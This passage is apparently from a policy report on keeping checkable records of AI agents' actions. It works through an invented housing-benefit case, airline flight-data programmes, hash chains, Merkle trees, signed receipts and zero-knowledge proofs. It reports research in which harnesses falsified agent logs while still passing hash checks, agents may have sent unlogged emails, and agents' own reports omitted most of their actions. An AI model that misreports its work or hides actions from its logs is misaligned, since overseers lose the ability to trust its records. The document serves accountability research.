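A second log could record who opened each entry, when, and for what stated purpose. Estonia's data tracker gives residents a similar record. The second log would mainly make the other restrictions easier to enforce, since a manager who opened 400 of one caseworker's entries in an afternoon would have to explain why. But readers can lie about their purpose, and a technician who copies the entire database may appear as a single visit. Someone outside the agency also needs to read the second log. Claimants could see who had opened entries about them, with a delay where immediate notice would alert the subject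 of a genuine fraud investigation.

### How airlines handle flight data

Airliners carry a crash-resistant recorder for accident investigators, and many have a second one that is easier to read. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees a programme, described in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), that lets American airlines analyse data from these recorders. The second recorder can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, which the airline typically collects every 3 to 20 days. Software then searches for events such as an aircraft banking more than 45 degrees or descending too fast on its approach, and analysts check whether each event was real or came from a faulty sensor.

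The aim is to find dangerous patterns, such as an airport where many crews descend too fast, before they cause an accident. The FAA says combined data have proved more useful than detailed data from one flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. But a manager could use the same measurements to identify pilots who flew badly.

Airlines limit this with a gatekeeper, typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. The programme hides the crew's identity when it first processes the data, and only the gatekeeper can recover it, for a limited time. Nobody may follow up an event with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally makes the contact. In the FAA's sample plan, the airline permanently removes identifying details after seven business days, and nobody can contact the crew after that.

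The union chooses the gatekeeper and may also negotiate the agreement that governs the programme. Its representatives help to review the data, and it has a say before the airline releases even combined data to outsiders. In the sample plan, the airline promises that no pilot will ever face discipline because of data from the programme.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) also limits punishment by the regulator. If the FAA has approved an airline's programme, it will not use the data in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA had first proposed to keep the power to use the data for "remedial" enforcement, but it dropped that proposal after airlines and pilots' associations objected strongly. They had already said they would not continue with the programmes unless the FAA put protection into its regulations,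 and Congress had told the FAA to propose such protection.

The protection covers the data but not the underlying conduct, so the FAA can still act on violations that its inspectors discover independently. It can also use trends in the data to decide where to send inspectors. If an airline fails to correct a safety problem, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection for any data the airline collects afterwards.

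European rules require a similar programme for large commercial aeroplanes. The EAFDM's *Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015), advice from a group of European aviation authorities, sets out the exceptions more fully. Managers and crew representatives sign a written confidentiality procedure, which must define when the airline can lift confidentiality for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Accident investigations take precedence over the programme's rules. Inspectors should check whether pilots can see data from their own flights and get help interpreting it.

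The EAFDM supports this restraint because talking to a crew that trusts the programme can often produce more useful information than forcing it to file a report. Similarly, a caseworker might admit he was working to a target if he knew his managers couldn't use the log against him.

The evidence that these programmes make flying safer is fairly weak. The FAA's 2004 guidance says that airlines with such programmes agree that the programmes have prevented serious incidents and accidents. An FAA trial that began in 1995 found that they produced objective safety information unavailable from any other source. Neither finding compares accident rates at similar airlines with and without a programme, which would be difficult because accidents were already rare and the 12 operators with programmes in 2001 were nearly all major airlines. There is better evidence that employers, unions and a regulator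 can agree to restrict a record of people's work and still find it worth keeping, since they did so in these programmes.

The precedent also has a large gap, because the gatekeeper protects the pilot, who is like the caseworker, while the claimant is more like a passenger, who sees none of the data. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps the information the regulator receives from approved programmes out of public view. Passengers can perhaps accept this because the pilots are on the same aircraft and share the danger, but a caseworker doesn't risk losing his own home when the agent stops the wrong person's payments.

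The FAA's rule protects the airline as well as its pilots. If the housing agency had the same protection, a regulator couldn't use the log to penalise it for version 14. The FAA had to offer airlines something because the programme was voluntary, but a legislature can order a public agency to keep a log. The legislature could therefore give the agency's workers the protection that pilots have without extending it to the agency.

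### The housing case under these rules

Suppose the agency keeps the working log, an ombudsman holds a sealed copy, the caseworkers' union appoints a gatekeeper, and an independent adjudicator approves searches. Each party would then see a different part of the record.

| Party | What it sees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The receipt, who has opened her entry, and the full entry if she needs it for a dispute | Nothing about other claimants |
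| Caseworker | His own instructions and who has read them | No personal copies of claimants' files |
| His managers | Results for each rule, and entries without staff names | The gatekeeper must agree before they learn whose entry it is |
| Developer | The agent's steps and errors, without names or medical details | Only for finding and fixing faults |
| Auditor | Version 14 entries without names | The adjudicator approves each search |
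| Tribunal | The full entry, from the ombudsman's copy if necessary | Only cases before it |
| Police | Particular entries, with a court order | No general searches |
| Journalists and charities | Summary statistics with added noise | No individual entries without further approval |

On Monday the claimant reads "No explanation on file" and remembers that she explained the arrears over the phone. She quotes the reference ACT-20931, and a reviewer opens the note and cancels the suspension before she misses any rent. If the agency refuses to release the entry, the tribunal can get it from the ombudsman.

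The reviewer also reports a possible fault in version 14. The auditor searches the de-identified entries, finds 10,000 suspensions that involved back pay, and asks the adjudicator to let the agency identify the people it should repay. But the agency could ignore this finding unless it has a duty to act on it.

That duty matters more than the receipts. In the earlier invented example, 150 of the 10,000 claimants won a correction. Suppose that receipts now reach 90 per cent of them and contain enough of the entry that claimants don't need to make a separate request. If half still understand the mistake and 20 per cent of those win a correction, 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 900 people succeed. This is six times as many, but it leaves 9,100 people without their money.

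The caseworker gains some protection too. His managers can't use the log to compare his speed with his colleagues', but they can ask the gatekeeper to find out why he wrote "Clear the income flags before the weekend". A gatekeeper appointed by the union might be reluctant to expose a member who had deliberately cut off claimants he disliked, so the adjudicator should be able to lift the protection in cases of deliberate misconduct without the gatekeeper's consent. The protection also doesn't stop the tribunal from reading his instruction if it bears on the claimant's appeal.

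### Privacy, cost, gaming and delay

Every extra copy of the log could be stolen or demanded by a court. The ombudsman could reduce the risk by storing references to the hospital letter instead of the letter itself, but these would be useless if the agency deleted the original. Encryption would stop most thieves, but a court could still order whoever held the keys to unlock the copy. A second copy therefore makes most sense for decisions where losing the evidence would do more harm than a leak. That is probably true of a decision to stop someone's housing payment, but it is not true of a decision to move an appointment.

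The rules would also take considerable time and staff to introduce. The FAA warns in its guidance that designing and launching a flight-data programme takes months, and that a typical programme needs a manager, at least one analyst and a team of experienced pilots. Running the rules may take less work in some respects. In 2001 the FAA estimated that an airline would spend one extra hour a month sending it summaries, because the airline already produced them. A small charity with one agent couldn't afford its own custodian and gatekeeper, but it could share them with others. Lighter rules for low-risk agents would also reduce the burden on many small deployers.

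Some people would abuse the receipts. A fraudster could learn from them which records the agent checks, and scammers could send fake ones to collect claimants' bank details. The agency could hide a specific fraud signal if the adjudicator agreed, but it has no good reason to hide the rule itself, since claimants must know it to follow it. Receipts should never ask for bank details, and claimants should be able to check a receipt's identifier through the agency's official website or phone line. The review team must also confirm who is asking, or anyone who found the receipt could use it to get the claimant's file.

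Criminals who run their own agents will send no receipts. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to encourage others who run their own agents to adopt such measures. Courts could consider compliance when deciding a user's liability, and a non-profit organisation could certify agent identifiers for free, as Let's Encrypt does for secure websites. A payments company could also refuse any order to stop a benefit if the order lacked an action identifier. None of this would catch a determined criminal, so the police would still need other evidence.

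Finally, if an auditor has to wait two weeks for permission to search, the agent could suspend thousands more people in the meantime. The rules could let an auditor search immediately in an emergency, as long as the second log recorded the search and the adjudicator reviewed it within a few days. Auditors might then be tempted to call every search an emergency, so the adjudicator should publish how many emergency searches they made and how many it later found unjustified. Deleting names early can also end an inquiry, as when an airline discovers on the eighth business day that it needs to speak to a crew. The rules could therefore stop the agency from deleting any entries related to a complaint once someone has filed it.

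## How to detect altered or missing entries

Even if the agency gives the claimant her log entry, she has little reason to trust it. The agency is her opponent in the appeal, and its staff run the database. After she complained, a technician could have added a line about a caseworker reviewing the suspension, much as Fujitsu could edit branch accounts in the Horizon cases. With an ordinary database, she might have no way to tell. Even an honest agency can't prove that it left the entry alone.

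A tamper-evident log doesn't stop the technician, but it lets somebody else detect the change later.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tamper evidence relies on cryptographic hashes, the fingerprints that Sharif's draft would store in place of an agent's raw input. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of the claimant's entry in March could therefore check whether the entry the agency produced in September was the same.

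In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If a technician edits entry ACT-20931, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Updating that stored hash changes the next entry's own hash, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit.

A hash chain cannot expose an edit to the last entry, because no entry follows it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a 10,000-entry test log at ten positions, and the chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry. Chains are also slow to check. A claimant who held only the latest hash would need data from every entry after hers, which could exceed 30 megabytes in a log of a million entries.

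A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The agency hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With 1,048,576 entries this takes 20 rounds, because 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576. To prove that the claimant's entry is in the tree, the agency gives her the entry and, for each round, the hash that joins with hers. Her adviser's software repeats the 20 steps and should arrive at the root. The proof is small:

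20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to a proof. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, reports 448-byte proofs, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. This is the expected number because 10,000 is between 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) and 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384).

The proof contains no other claimant's details, but one of its hashes comes from a single neighbouring entry. The agency should add random data to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess what a short entry contained and check the guess against the hash.

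### Who holds the root

The tree is of little use to the claimant if only the agency has the root. The agency could edit her entry, rebuild the tree in seconds and give her a valid proof for the new root. It could also keep two versions of the log and show one to her and the other to an auditor. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparing ten such duplicate histories with roots already published elsewhere exposed all of them, while the chain and the tree exposed none.

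Somebody else therefore has to receive each root soon after the agency computes it, because until then the agency can edit entries without leaving a trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root on a public blockchain after every 100 entries. If an agent acts once a second, that leaves up to 100 seconds for an undetectable edit. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral to trust. In the housing case, the agency could send each root to the ombudsman, who would learn nothing about any claimant from it. However, a deleted entry cannot be recovered from a root, as it could be from a sealed copy of the log.

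The agency could also print the entry's 64-character hash on the notice it sends the claimant. If it later revised the entry, the new hash would not match the one on her notice, and it would have trouble denying that the entry had existed. The agency could still refuse to release the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a published root doesn't make the entry, or the key to decrypt it, available to anyone.

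These methods already work on a very large scale for website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. Certificate Transparency records billions of these certificates in public Merkle logs, where outsiders can look for false ones. Logging for AI agents is far behind. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

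### What an unaltered log can leave out

A hash can reveal later changes to an agency's log, but not whether the log was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by modifying a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, to falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

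Some logs are incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the message and logged neither the message nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model, and each log still looked complete.

Reading more carefully helped only somewhat. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, recognised 37 per cent of the records that the researchers had altered and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the genuine ones. Separate software kept a second log of the messages between harness and model, the programs the agent ran and the files it changed. Comparing the two logs worked much better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

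Whoever runs the agent might rewrite the second log as well. But in that test, the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the second log exactly. The developer's copies could provide a similar check in the housing case, unless the agency had arranged for the developer to store nothing. Even if a copy existed, it would confirm only that the model wrote the false statement "No explanation on file".

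An entry may also contain too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. Agents' own summaries are no substitute for a log. Across 5,115 sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the average report mentioned only 9.4 per cent of what the agent had done.

### Estimating how many entries are missing

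If two incomplete logs cover the same actions, their overlap gives some idea of how many actions both missed. Suppose the agency's log contains 800 suspensions and the payments company's contains 750, with 600 in both. The agency recorded 600 of the company's 750, or 80 per cent. If it also recorded 80 per cent of all suspensions, there were 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000 in total. The two logs contain 950 between them, so about 50 are in neither.

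Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions while repeatedly shutting down the logging software. The true total was within the estimated 95 per cent range in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent.

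The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that did not appear in the remaining record, and the range then contained the true total only about 19 per cent of the time. An agency could create a similar pattern by leaving its most embarrassing suspensions out of every log. The estimate is therefore more useful to an overseer looking for accidental losses than to a claimant who suspects deliberate ones.

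Numbering every action consecutively is simpler, and a gap in the numbers would show that an entry was missing. Theodoro found that this worked better when the counter numbered every action and records disappeared one at a time. But an action that bypassed the counter would leave no gap in the numbers.

### A firm that says a person approves every email

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what it would take to check a typical promise about an agent. In their invented example, a firm whose agent summarises files and emails documents states that "a person approves every external email".

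Nobody can check that statement as it stands, because it specifies no policy, period or records. Zhao and colleagues narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under the firm's policy, a person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sent each one. They also name three records that would settle the matter: the log the agent writes itself, the approvals recorded by an authorisation server, and the deliveries recorded by a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Under their decision rule, the verdict can be supported, contradicted or undecidable.

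The agent's settings alone can't settle the firm's claim, since they show what the agent was able to send but not what it sent. For one email, the agent's log, the gateway's log and the authorisation server's log all agree, so that email met the policy. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. The confirmation doesn't support the claim because it came from the agent's chat interface, which the agent's operators control.

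A third email also lacks an approval, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data. The lost log might have contained the approval, so it is undecidable whether this email was sent without one. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failure, not as proof that the firm broke its policy.

In the last case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Someone who checked only the log, without the gateway's record, would not know about the fourth email.

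Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log could not have been enough on its own. In one possible month, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both months, so any rule that reads only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

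They derive three conditions from this. To reliably find the claim supported, someone needs (1) independent evidence that would reveal any email that broke the policy and (2) independent evidence that a person approved each email, including its recipient and attachment. (3) Signatures and hash chains can't replace evidence that the log is complete, because they protect only the entries somebody wrote. Contradicting the claim is easier, since one proven exception is enough.

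The proofs work only if the independent record-keepers are accurate and outside the control of the team under audit. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. That may satisfy the firm's auditor, but the housing claimant would have less reason to trust the agency's IT department than to trust an outside payments company. Zhao and colleagues have also not tested the method on a real agent.

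If the housing agency said that a caseworker reviewed every suspension, an "approved" field written by the agent would not prove it. The agency would need a separate record of the caseworker approving the suspension of claim 7731. If that record was missing, "undecidable" would be an honest verdict, but the claimant would go without her rent if she had to prove her case. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a question. The agency should bear it in the housing case, at least if it had a duty to keep the record, because the claimant had no way to preserve it.

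### Receipts signed by the other party

Some proposals would have the organisation that receives an agent's request sign a record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the receiving service signs a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public Merkle log. The organisation running the agent can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key.

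A payments company could use this to prove that it received the order to suspend claim 7731 at 16:53 on Friday. But the claimant could not read the receipt, because the agency owns the agent. Figuera suggests giving a regulator a second key. The company could in principle encrypt a copy for the claimant too, but she would first need her own key and a way to keep it safe.

Collusion would defeat both receipts and the separate records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. There is also no receipt when the agent acts without calling a participating service, and whoever runs the public log can withhold some receipts while returning others that pass every check. More immediately, no services had adopted the system when Figuera wrote in May 2026, and they had little reason to.

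Other "receipts" come from the agent's side. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software running the agent signs a record of each tool's result. This can catch a model that reports five search results when the tool returned three, but not a dishonest operator who controls the software. *CATP* (2026) proposes signed receipts for an agent's permissions and specifies that they don't cover later entries or undisclosed logs.

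Signed records may have a better chance of adoption in online shopping, because both sides benefit from knowing what they agreed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of four large merchants and found no signed offer before the point of purchase, so the only evidence of the terms at that point was the agent's own record. The researchers did not complete any purchases, so the merchants might have provided better evidence afterwards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol requires merchants that use it to sign the checkout, which would stop them from later denying the terms. This would help the shopper directly, since she is both the agent's user and the person who loses money.

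### Proving one fact without showing the log

An auditor may need only a few entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an agency could release three entries out of a thousand and keep the others secret. But anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch could open every entry in it.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less, because it shows that a statement about hidden data is true without showing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a prototype in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million limit without disclosing the amount. The EU's 2024 rules on digital identity wallets already mention the technique. These wallets should let people prove facts about themselves without handing over the underlying data.

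The housing agency could use a similar proof to show an auditor that every suspended claimant had recorded earnings above the limit, without revealing anyone's wages. The comparison with the limit would be correct, but the proof would conceal the mistake in how version 14 of the rule counts earnings. Gopalakrishna warns that a proof also can't establish that the hidden number matches the original source. The suggested remedy uses secure hardware to certify which program read the number, but Gopalakrishna has so far tested it only with a simulated certifying authority.

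More ambitious proposals would prove that a whole sequence of actions followed a policy (*INTCC*, 2026) or that an agent's output was genuine, while hiding parts of how it was produced (*VET Your Agent*, 2025). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a need for such proofs, because full audit trails can expose people who had no part in the work, but treats proofs about chains of several agents as a research problem. Proving that a language model computed its answer correctly is harder still. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

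*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a sealed bundle for each grant application, which would do more for the people affected. Anyone with the bundle and the necessary reference data could check which model, marking criteria and application the funder had used, without seeing the model. A rejected applicant could find out whether the funder had assessed the right file. If the agency gave the housing claimant a similar bundle, it could prove to her that the agent had applied version 14.

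### Who gains from each technique

These checks need little enough computing power that it should rarely determine whether to use them. The figures below come from the designers' own tests, mostly on a single computer, and leave out staff and legal costs.

| Technique | Status for AI agents | Measured cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain and Merkle tree, with the root kept by the deployer | Prototypes, and some products with hash chains | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry | The deployer |
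| Root published elsewhere | Prototype; widely used for website certificates | About $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain, at assumed prices | Anyone who can also get the entry |
| Second log outside the harness | Research prototype | Storage of about 2.8 times the size of the original records | Investigators |
| Receipt signed by the outside service | Prototype with no adopters in May 2026 | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to check; 467 bytes | The agent's owner |
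| Zero-knowledge proof that a number is within a limit | Prototype | 6.2 milliseconds to create, 1.0 to check; 608 bytes | The person whose data stays hidden, and the deployer |

The deployer gains most from the first technique because a tribunal is more likely to believe a log that nobody has altered. That is fair if the log is accurate, but if it gives a false reason or omits the claimant's explanation, she has to challenge a record that now looks more authoritative. *Mandato* (2026) proposes adding timestamps from officially approved providers, which under EU law would give parts of the log a presumption of integrity. The presumption would cover only whether anyone had changed the record, but a busy tribunal might treat it as evidence that the contents were true.

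Expert guidance only partly addresses this imbalance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers make logs tamper-evident and that developers let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In the housing case, the end user is the caseworker, not the claimant. A legislature could instead let the agency rely on the added weight of a tamper-evident log only if it had sent the roots to the ombudsman on time and given the claimant her entry before the hearing.
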